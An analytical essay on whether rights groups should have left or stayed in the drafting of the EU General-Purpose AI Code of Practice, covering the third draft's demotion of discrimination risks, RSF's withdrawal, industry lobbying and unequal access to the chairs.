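# Leaving or staying: civil society and the drafting of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

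## What the Code of Practice is and why its third draft caused a dispute

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can meet some of their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from companies, academics, governments and non-profit groups. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, no longer required companies to check their most powerful models for large-scale discrimination, and it left most other risks to fundamental rights to the companies' judgement. Human rights groups had to choose between leaving the drafting in protest and staying to try to get the text changed. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which defends press freedom, left on 2 April. Many others stayed and campaigned in public.

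The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It includes rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a provider. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must also keep technical documentation. The most capable models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm, so their providers must also test them, assess and reduce this risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

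The Act sets out these duties in a few lines and does not specify which tests a provider should run or how much risk is too much. The Code was meant to supply that detail.

### What Article 56 provides

Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees the rules on general-purpose AI, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. A code should cover, among other things, the type and nature of systemic risks and how providers assess and manage them. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". Rights groups therefore started with a weaker formal position than the companies, although the article also requires the AI Office to aim for a code that takes account of everyone with an interest, including people affected by AI.

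Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs can cite the Code to show the AI Office how it complies with the Act, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means and may face more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments, and that it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. These incentives explain why the Code's exact wording mattered so much even to people who could not sign it.

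Article 56 also allowed the Commission to lay down "common rules" if a code could not be ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Commission would do this by a legal act that needs no company's signature. In 2025 the AI Office assessed the code's adequacy together with the AI Board, which represents the member states. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since given that task to the Commission.

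### Who wrote the text

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Drafting began with an online meeting on 30 September. Participants joined one or more of four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, the second with identifying and assessing systemic risks, the third with technical safeguards, and the fourth with how companies govern risk internally.

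The first draft, of 36 pages, appeared on 14 November 2024, and participants sent in 354 written responses. A second draft of 66 pages followed on 19 December and drew 336 more. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025. It came out on 11 March, and participants had until 30 March to comment. The Act required a finished Code by 2 May, but the drafters published the final text on 10 July.

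The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gives a total of around 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of the member states and observers from Europe and abroad. The lower figure of nearly 400 refers to approved organisations. Laura Caroli, writing after the second draft in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, put industry at roughly 20 percent of participants. She divided civil society into organisations worried about extreme risks from advanced AI, more traditional consumer and human rights groups, and rightsholders (authors, publishers and other copyright owners). All three groups wanted stricter obligations, but on different subjects.

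Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (here "the chairs") drafted the Code, rather than these participants. The AI Office appointed them for their expertise and independence, and did not pay them. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only the two responsible for copyright were lawyers. The AI Office organised the process and gave legal advice. The chairs collected comments, held meetings (some with providers alone), and then decided what to write.

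Participants never voted on the text. The bodies that write European technical standards must seek consensus, but the chairs could adopt rules that most participants rejected, and sometimes did. In practice, they were limited by the need for a Code that at least one major provider would sign and that the AI Office and the Board would find adequate. Companies could therefore put pressure on the chairs by hinting that they would not sign. Rights groups would not be signing the Code, so within the process they could only try to persuade the chairs. A group that left gave up only its chance to comment.

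### What changed between the second and third drafts

Much of the dispute concerned the Code's list of systemic risks, known as the risk taxonomy. The list had two tiers from the first draft, as critics acknowledged in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The third draft changed which risks were in each tier and how binding the second tier was for providers.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed risks in two tiers. Signatories committed to "treating" the five risks in the upper tier "as systemic risks", and "to considering" those in the lower tier when they looked for further systemic risks. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept four risks in the upper tier, which signatories "shall select for further assessment and, where necessary, mitigation". It renamed the lower tier "Other types of risks for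 potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Loss of human control over AI | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Large-scale manipulation | Upper tier, with election interference as an example | Upper tier, without any mention of elections |
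| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Upper tier | Lower tier, as "risk to non-discrimination" |
| Privacy; child sexual abuse material; non-consensual intimate images | Lower tier | Lower tier, with looser wording |

Discrimination is one example of a risk affected by the move. Suppose dozens of firms build recruitment software on one powerful model that tends to rate applicants from a particular ethnic group lower. The second draft described almost exactly this case, mentioning models that could pass "illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". The provider would have had to treat the risk as systemic, which meant defining levels of risk, including one it considered unacceptable, and explaining which safeguards applied at each level.

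Under the third draft, the same provider would first ask whether it could reasonably foresee its model posing such a risk. If so, it would ask whether the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models are biased too, so the provider could argue that bias is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave the risk unselected. It would then have no duty under the Code to work out how the harm might come about or to measure it. Outside assessors might also miss the omission. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Brussels office of the Centre for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, pointed out that assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified.

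Critics called the lower tier "optional", which seems a fair description of how it would probably have worked, because the provider decided whether both conditions for selecting a risk were met. But a provider that found them met had to select the risk and record its selection in a report to the AI Office. Discriminatory bias also remained on a separate list of model tendencies from which systemic risks can arise. The chairs themselves used "optional" for defining levels of risk, which signatories had to do for the upper tier but not for the lower one.

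Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were already in the lower tier in December, under the heading of fundamental rights, so the third draft did not demote them as it did other risks. It did remove the plain commitment to consider them.

The copyright section shrank from eleven measures to six. The chairs responsible for it described the new version as simpler and clearer, but several duties also became lighter:

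- Under the second draft, signatories had to publish a summary of their copyright policy. The third draft only encouraged them to.
- A provider that obtained training data from someone else had previously committed to seek assurances that the data complied with copyright law. Now it had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the web crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may collect.
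- The duty to keep crawlers away from piracy sites narrowed from "widely known" sites to those that European courts or public authorities had recognised as such.

Some changes in the third draft went against the companies. It added a flat ban on getting around paywalls and ended small companies' exemption from handling complaints by rightsholders. The press was still dissatisfied. In *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, a Euronews report, Kroet quoted Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands. He said the draft raised serious questions about "whether no code is better than this code". He argued that copyright law requires a company to obtain lawful access, and that a promise of best efforts falls short of this.

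### Why the chairs split the list

The chairs gave their reasons in short notes inside the third draft. One reason was legal. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, and the chairs wrote that they had sharpened the list to match. For example, only a very capable model can give someone real help in building a biological weapon, whereas almost any model can treat people unfairly.

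They also argued that other rules could deal better with some of the risks they had removed but still considered serious. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. In the AI Act, an AI system is a product that may contain a model. A firm that sells recruitment software, for example, knows what decisions its customers make with it and can test it on realistic applications, while the developer of the underlying model may know neither the customers nor the use. On this view, the duty to prevent discrimination should fall on the firm that sells the product.

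The science was also uncertain and changing fast, so the chairs did not want to fix too small a set of risks or the wrong methods for assessing them. The lower tier left room for providers to assess more risks later.

CDT answered the first two arguments. On the definition, it pointed out that the Act names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, and that one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, so bias can grow with capability. The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act took the same side, writing in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, that voluntary assessment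 of these risks "was never the intention".

The text of the Act partly supports each side. The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" favour the chairs because they appear in the definition itself, and a recital cannot override an article. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and the chairs' reading gives those words little effect.

CDT had the stronger argument about the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers run neither. The Digital Markets Act does not require assessments of risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR applies to personal data in models, but regulators were still working out how. The AI Act's rules on systems cover only some products, and a firm that builds on someone else's model often cannot remove a bias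 in the model. The draft also did not require the provider to tell that firm what it had done to detect bias in the training data. The chairs' argument is therefore much weaker for flaws that every product inherits from a model than for harms that depend on how a product is used.

In July 2026 the European Union banned AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies to systems and leaves providers free to develop the technical capability, which fits the chairs' view of where such harms are best controlled. But lawmakers also wrote of an "urgent need" for an explicit prohibition, so the laws the chairs had pointed to in March 2025 had evidently left a gap.

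### Industry's objections

Industry lobby groups saw some improvement in the third draft but still objected to it. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, which represents large technology firms, told Kroet that it made only "limited progress" on its predecessor. He objected to copyright and transparency duties that he said would threaten trade secrets, and to "burdensome external risk assessments". Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which lobbies for internet companies, thought the draft somewhat improved but said that parts of it still went beyond the AI Act, such as the duty to have outsiders assess a model before and after its release.

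That complaint had some basis. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not expressly require an outside assessor. The second draft had called for independent assessment before release only in limited cases. The third draft required it for every model with systemic risk unless the provider could show that the model was safe enough not to need it. So in this draft the chairs tightened the checks on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons while loosening those on discrimination.

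Some in the industry disliked the upper tier for reasons closer to those of the rights groups. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, had criticised the choice of risks since the first version and did so again in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the draft. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. The larger lobby groups, however, asked for fewer obligations overall, and they represented companies whose signatures the Code needed.

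## The case for leaving the drafting

RSF announced on 2 April 2025 that it was leaving the drafting because of "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the proven dangers of AI for access to reliable information. He added that RSF had not been heard and would not play the "idiots utiles" (useful idiots), De La Feld reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025).

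During the drafting, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and the false information that language models regularly produce. Before the drafting began, it had made seven recommendations in *AI and the Right to Information* (June 2024). It asked for comprehensive regulation to protect the right to reliable information, and it wanted the AI Office to consult mainly groups that represent the public interest. The AI Office did nearly the opposite when it gave model providers their own meetings with the chairs.

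Bruttin's description of the text was somewhat too harsh. The third draft still required providers of the most capable models to assess large-scale manipulation, which would plausibly include some organised disinformation. But the chairs had dropped election interference as an example, and a chatbot that misreports the news without anyone intending to deceive would probably not count as manipulation. RSF could point to no firm duty in the draft that covered such misreporting.

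RSF lost little by leaving when it did, because the last round of written comments had closed three days earlier. It did give up its place in the remaining discussions with the chairs.

### Who else left or threatened to

RSF is the only organisation known by name to have left. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the drafting, mentions "some civil society organisations" that walked out, but names only RSF.

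Pulse-Z, a news site, reported after the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that a few academics and charity staff were thinking of leaving the drafting because they felt that nobody was listening, though none had quit by then. The article did not name them, but it quoted a critic with similar views, Karine Caunes, who runs an organisation called Digihumanism. She thought the process was pointless if it only made decisions look fair. The article still listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks, so this talk of leaving seems to have started under the second draft, before the changes that led RSF to leave.

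Many more organisations protested by letter. On 21 March, the European Federation of Journalists and associations of writers and literary translators sent a letter calling the third draft "toxic" and "industry-friendly" (*Not fit for purpose*, 2025). In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society participants wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to object to the downgrading of risks to fundamental rights and children. They also acknowledged the chairs' efforts, which suggests they were not about to leave.

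### The argument from legitimacy

Other participants also made the argument behind Bruttin's phrase about useful idiots. According to this argument, rights groups cannot change what the Code says, but their participation lets the Commission present it as the product of a broad and open process. They would therefore do better to leave than to help the Commission approve a text they oppose. One civil society representative, who stayed and spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory, said, "If we keep engaging in the process, they get to rubber stamp it." The same person also feared that the text would get worse if the groups were absent.

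There is good evidence that the Commission used participation in this way. When it published the third draft, it wrote that each draft "reflects the views of stakeholders" in the working groups and provider workshops. Rights groups that had just seen discrimination moved to the lower tier could reasonably resent that sentence. Elsewhere the Commission called the process "inclusive and transparent". The AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, so including it could count in the Code's favour. One of the two law professors who wrote the copyright section has since listed stakeholder support among the sources of the Code's legitimacy.

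But the same chair gave more weight to the formal assessments by the Commission and the AI Board, which did not depend on any rights group. RSF was also one of nearly 400 approved organisations. Because RSF is well known, its departure could embarrass the Commission, but the Commission could still call the process inclusive as long as most of the others stayed. The argument is much stronger for a joint walk-out than for one organisation leaving alone, and no joint walk-out took place.

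It is harder to tell whether participants could change the text. The rules gave them no vote. According to the copyright chair, the text had to respect the red lines of the key actors: the chairs, the providers and the Commission. Civil society was not among them. Companies also used their power to withhold a signature. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part.

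Like RSF, organisations of authors and performers felt ignored. In a letter of 17 February 2025, which the European Federation of Journalists published as *AI Code of Practice* (2025), they complained that the second draft failed to take their comments into account. Such complaints are weak evidence by themselves, because a chair can read a comment carefully and still reject it. The better evidence is how the AI Office ran the meetings and what companies asked for.

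### What the lobbying investigation found

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published their investigation on 30 April 2025, four weeks after RSF left. They interviewed insiders, some of whom asked for anonymity, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones from Google and Microsoft.

Their main finding was that model providers had access to the chairs through dedicated workshops. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. Google, however, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.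 There were more of these other organisations, but model developers had little need for greater numbers when they could talk to the chairs in small meetings.

For everyone else, contact with the chairs came mostly in large online meetings. Participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them through Slido, an online tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. During the meetings, participants could not write comments or unmute themselves. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, they could respond to speakers only with emojis. Some filter was unavoidable with hundreds of people on a call, but voting favours questions that many people share over a specialist's objection to one clause, and such objections often improve a legal text.

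The format also made it hard for participants to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

Participants also had little time. The AI Office generally allowed two weeks for written comments after a meeting. Participants who wanted to speak about a document sometimes had to apply before seeing it. The third draft came nearly a month late and without warning. Many non-profit groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process, so such surprises were harder for them to handle than for a company with a large policy team.

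Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own, but they got one only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them there that "only minor changes" were still possible. If that is accurate, it is the most damaging detail in the investigation, because it means rights groups got their first dedicated meeting when the chairs no longer expected to change much. It also makes RSF's decision to leave at that stage easier to understand.

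In their lobby papers, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that large-scale illegal discrimination should move to the list of optional risks. The third draft then moved it there. The investigators concluded that the companies had coordinated and that they "got their way".

The identical wording is strong evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence that the lobbying caused the change. The chairs gave their own legal reasons for shortening the list, and may have found those reasons convincing regardless of who raised them. The companies had also sent these papers to member states, so the papers do not show what anyone told the chairs in the provider workshops. They do suggest that equal access to the chairs would not have given civil society equal influence, since companies also had the staff to press the same point with national governments.

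The companies did not win on every point, either. Pulse-Z reported that a coalition of AI safety advocates, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had written to the drafters with four requests, the first being mandatory independent checks of AI models. The third draft went a long way towards this by widening the duty of outside assessment, a change that industry lobby groups objected to. The letter may not have persuaded the chairs, just as the lobby papers may not have, but the text clearly could move in a direction that civil society wanted and companies did not. The claim that participants cannot change the outcome is therefore too strong in general. It fits the groups concerned with discrimination and information much better than those concerned with extreme risks.

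The investigation also covered the consultants the AI Office had hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for example, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. Insiders said the consultants collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. A rights group's criticism of Microsoft could therefore have reached the chairs in a summary by one of Microsoft's business partners. The investigators presented no example of a consultant distorting a summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants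 influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) that the two campaign groups nevertheless prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

### How the Commission and a chair answered

The Commission rejected the charge of unequal treatment. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

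The second half of that answer is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements. In its report on the first provider workshop, the European Commission said that providers would have "special workshops" with the chairs to contribute to each stage of the drafting, "in addition to their participation in the plenary". Providers therefore had a way to contribute that others lacked. Regnier denied that there was a difference, although the Commission could have argued that it was justified.

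In a later academic article, the copyright chair did argue for treating providers differently, partly because Article 56(3) gives them a stronger role in drawing up a code. Only providers have to meet the duties the Code describes, and only they can sign it. They also know best how their models work and what they cannot do. Finally, the chairs were free to meet separately with anyone who asked.

Most of this is a persuasive case for holding provider workshops. A measure that no company can carry out protects nobody, and the chairs could most easily learn from the companies which measures were workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, whom the investigators quoted, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, although the Act did not require it, and gave providers direct access. But none of these reasons explains why other participants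 did not get the minutes, or why civil society had to wait until after the third draft for a workshop. The Act allowed the AI Office to treat providers differently, but did not require it to give everyone else so little access. By the chair's own account, live contact with other stakeholders was otherwise limited to four plenary sessions in which few of them could speak, which confirms part of the complaint.

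The offer of separate meetings would be a good answer if rights groups had known about it and used it. It is not publicly known how many asked for a meeting or got one. The chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval, so outsiders cannot easily check.

Complaints about access continued after RSF refused to lend the process legitimacy and left. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. They thought this undermined the process's legitimacy.

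### Why rightsholders preferred no Code

The rightsholders' position sounds more radical than RSF's. In a joint statement of 28 March 2025, 38 of their organisations declared: "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." According to Fortune (2025), the coalition included international federations of film producers, record companies and journalists, as well as the Federation of European Publishers. UPFI (2025) published a comment in French from Helen Smith of IMPALA, which represents independent music companies. She said that the AI Act should have given creators the tools to enforce their rights, that the draft did not do so, and that she too would have preferred no code.

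A weak Code could be worse than no Code. Without one, copyright law and the AI Act would still have applied to every provider, and each would have had to show the AI Office by other means that its copyright policy was good enough. The Commission could also have used its power to lay down common rules. Once the AI Office had accepted a weak Code, the Commission would have little reason to write its own rules, and a company could cite its signature as evidence that it was complying. The European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) wrote of a "presumption of conformity" in *"Completely unacceptable" and "fundamentally flawed"* (2025). That overstates the legal effect of signing, but signing would still help a company whose policy did no more than the Code asked.

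The preference was coherent but risky, because it relied on the Commission. The Act allowed the Commission to write common rules but did not require it to, and the Commission would have faced the same pressures that rightsholders blamed for the third draft. Virkkunen had promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden" for companies, and in April the US mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the Code. Rightsholders could still use copyright law, although Nina George of the European Writers' Council pointed out that authors cannot file complaints unless they know which works a company has used. RSF had no comparable legal claim against a model that gets the news wrong.

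Organisations could also refuse to support the draft without leaving. CEATL reported the joint statement and said in the same notice that it was taking part in the drafting. An organisation that most wants a strong Code, but would rather have none than a weak one, has reason to keep working on the text until the end and to withhold its support if the text does not improve. RSF left because it thought its presence was helping the Commission and the companies more than the right to information. Its stated reasons did not include wanting no Code.

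## The case for staying in the drafting

The anonymous civil society representative who worried about giving the Commission a rubber stamp stayed in the drafting anyway. They told Corporate Europe Observatory they feared that "the bare minimums are lowered if we're not there".

The argument for staying is that civil society had no veto, so the chairs could finish the Code without it. If rights groups left, companies would keep asking for lighter duties and fewer people would object. A group that left would also lose early sight of the chairs' plans and the chance to win back lost protections in each round of comments.

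The chairs needed companies to sign the Code, which is the best reason to think that civil society's absence would matter. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign it, so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign". On this account, the chairs had a constant incentive to weaken the text, and somebody had to push for a stronger one. But members of the European Parliament and well-known academics were also pushing for this, and they did not need a place in the drafting to be heard.

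### Whether another round of comments could help

Rights groups had taken part from the start, but the protections they cared about most had become weaker. According to Fortune, under the first draft companies clearly had to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The third draft narrowed this to large-scale manipulation and made it optional to consider discrimination as a risk. CDT pointed out that the second draft encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, while the third called for publication only where necessary to deal with systemic risks.

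Those who stayed could argue that the text would have become even weaker without them. Nobody can check this, because the chairs never wrote a draft without civil society. But the drafts did sometimes get stronger. CDT credited the third draft with making companies set out how they would decide against releasing a model when its safeguards were not good enough, and welcomed its stronger outside assessment. These gains did little for victims of discrimination while that risk stayed in the lower tier, but a group that got discrimination moved back to the upper tier would have secured all of these safeguards against it at once.

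Little time was left for this, since the European Commission had announced on 11 March that the third draft opened the last round, with discussions and a civil society workshop to follow. Participants had different impressions of their chances. Article 19's Dinah van der Geest heard that only minor changes were possible, whereas the European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), praised the chairs' "openness and constructive approach" and thanked them for the workshop. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, met the AI Office on 25 March and told Fortune afterwards that there was "space for improvement". It was therefore reasonable at the end of March to expect that another set of comments might achieve something.

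### What a place in the drafting gave and what it cost

Early access to the text was a limited benefit of staying. The Commission published all three drafts, and there was no fourth before the final text. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that other participants saw an overview of the final text on 3 July, a week before publication. For most of those three months, a group that had stayed probably knew little more about the wording than RSF did.

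Participants did learn how the drafters explained their choices and how firmly they held to them, but learning this took a lot of work. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined, and that these organisations "felt drowned out". Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that even some who applauded the inclusive process saw its speed and the technical knowledge it demanded as barriers. If a group had only one or two people working on the Code, a fortnight spent commenting on a draft left them less time to lobby national governments, whose representatives would help to judge whether the Code was adequate.

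But groups had already done most of this work by the time RSF left. Written comments had closed, and staying meant attending a few more meetings. The workload was a poor reason to leave by April 2025, though it had been a good reason for a small group not to join in September 2024.

### Public pressure from people who stayed

Groups that stayed could still criticize the draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that belonged to three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that optional assessment of rights risks was "UNACCEPTABLE". It wanted the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout, and it published a summary of its comments.

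The most important joint protest was the letter that 5Rights Foundation and others sent to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen between 25 and 28 March. Its 16 signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, Article 19, CDT Europe, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Writers' Council. Karine Caunes also signed, despite her earlier doubts about the process. The signatories wrote that they were all "engaged in detailed argument across the Code".

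The letter took on three justifications for the third draft:

- The chairs had said that they were building on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material.
- To the argument that firms building products on a model could deal with these risks better, they answered that the AI Act makes the model's provider assess systemic risks whatever duties others have.
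- They also rejected the view that a systemic risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities. Under Article 51, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models.

The last of these points identifies a real problem in the draft. In Tech Policy Press, two participants and a former parliamentary adviser gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek said R1 fell below the computing threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, partly because of how many people and businesses used it. DeepSeek could then sign the Code and, the writers argued, leave the model's harmful bias unaddressed. The company would thus face the strictest rules because of its model's reach, without having to examine some of the harms that reach makes worse. Even so,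 Article 51 does not change the definition of systemic risk, and the wording of that definition supports the chairs' reading.

The letter's one specific demand was that Virkkunen ensure the Code put child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights "in the list of types of systemic risk". The signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to cut the Code down so that more companies would sign. They wrote that "there has to be a limit to compromise" but did not say what they would do if the chairs went beyond it.

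The negotiators of the AI Act had written to Virkkunen just before. Eight people signed the letter: five sitting members of the European Parliament, two former members and Carme Artigas, the former Spanish minister who had negotiated for the member states. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the Parliament had sent it at the end of the previous week, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members. Agence Europe's date is probably wrong, since Fortune dates the letter to Tuesday 25 March and MLex's *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* reported it as sent that day.

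The negotiators argued that the draft confused the test for which models count as risky with the question of which risks their providers must assess. In their letter, they asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy. A court would probably give little weight to what negotiators said a year after the law passed about what they had intended. But the letter was politically harder to dismiss than one from campaigners, because its signatories came from four party groups and both lawmaking institutions. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, responded that she looked forward to engaging with everyone on the final version. The Commission said only that it reserved its position.

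### How inside knowledge reached the public

The article in Tech Policy Press shows how participants used what they learned. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe and David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, were taking part in the drafting, and their co-author, Laura Caroli, had worked on the AI Act in the Parliament. The chairs held their workshop for civil society on Monday 24 March under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. By Friday the three had published an account of it. They wrote that someone at the workshop had spoken of the need to reduce requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. They presented this alongside a note in the draft that made risk tiers optional for the lower-tier risks.

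Someone who read only the draft would have found the note but not the remark. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation depended even more on participants, since outsiders could hardly have known how the AI Office ran its online meetings. Much of the public campaign, however, needed no inside knowledge. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, published a detailed critique on 28 March that drew on the public text and other groups' comments. The critique called for rights risks to be mandatory and for outside assessment of all general-purpose models by default.

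By summer, the public campaign had partly turned from attacking the draft to defending the Code. On 25 June more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, both Nobel laureates, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose president signed, described the letter in *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks* as a call to resist last-minute pressure. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* lists three demands:

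- independent testing of models that could pose systemic risk
- a way to update the Code, with a faster procedure for emergencies
- 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the office as a whole

CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, also attributes to the letter a complaint that the March draft made rights assessments optional. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* presents that complaint as CAIDP's own. The second attribution is more likely to be right, since CAIDP had made the same point in its comments on the draft.

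The signatories argued that the Code deserved protection partly because more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed to it. They were using broad participation, which the Commission also used to defend itself, as an argument against the companies. This was risky because most of those stakeholders had not seen the wording since March. If the chairs had weakened the text in the meantime, the signatories would have been defending a Code they might not have supported.

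### Different aims among those who stayed

Rights and child-protection groups mainly wanted the chairs to require companies to assess the risks these groups worked on. 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's safety online, argued in *the EU’s Code of Practice for General Purpose AI cannot abandon children* that a company will not reduce a risk it does not recognise. AI safety groups prioritised independent evaluation and firm limits on the risk a company may accept. The think tank interface also argued for independent evaluation. It wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a company had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

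These aims were compatible, and many groups shared both. WITNESS and CDT supported outside assessment, while two think tanks that work on advanced AI, Pour Demain and The Future Society, signed the joint letter on rights and children. But the third draft had given safety groups much more of what they wanted than it gave rights groups. Safety groups could see it as a partial success that they needed to defend from industry, while rights groups saw it as a serious defeat.

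This probably made a joint exit less likely, although that is an inference from what each group had to lose, as there is no public record of them discussing one. A safety group that walked out over discrimination would have given up its chance to defend its own gains, whereas it gave up almost nothing by signing a letter. The rights groups also disagreed about how open the chairs were, which would have made a walk-out hard to organise even among themselves.

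The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, later acted in a way that fits this explanation. Its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, wrote with Caroli on 10 July that the Code had become substantially weaker and that civil society had had less access than companies. They still defended the Code against companies that wanted a two-year delay.

### Whether anyone would believe a threat to leave

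A threat to leave works only if the other side thinks the group might carry it out. A group that stays because the text would get worse without it has in effect told the AI Office that leaving would damage the group's own cause. The AI Office can then ignore the group's protests and still count it as a participant. Meta was in a much better position because it could refuse to sign, show compliance with the AI Act another way, and leave the Commission with a less successful Code.

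RSF's departure showed that an organisation might actually leave, which could have made a threat to leave more believable coming from others. No other named organisation is on record as having made that threat, and no group that stayed seems to have answered the objection directly in public.

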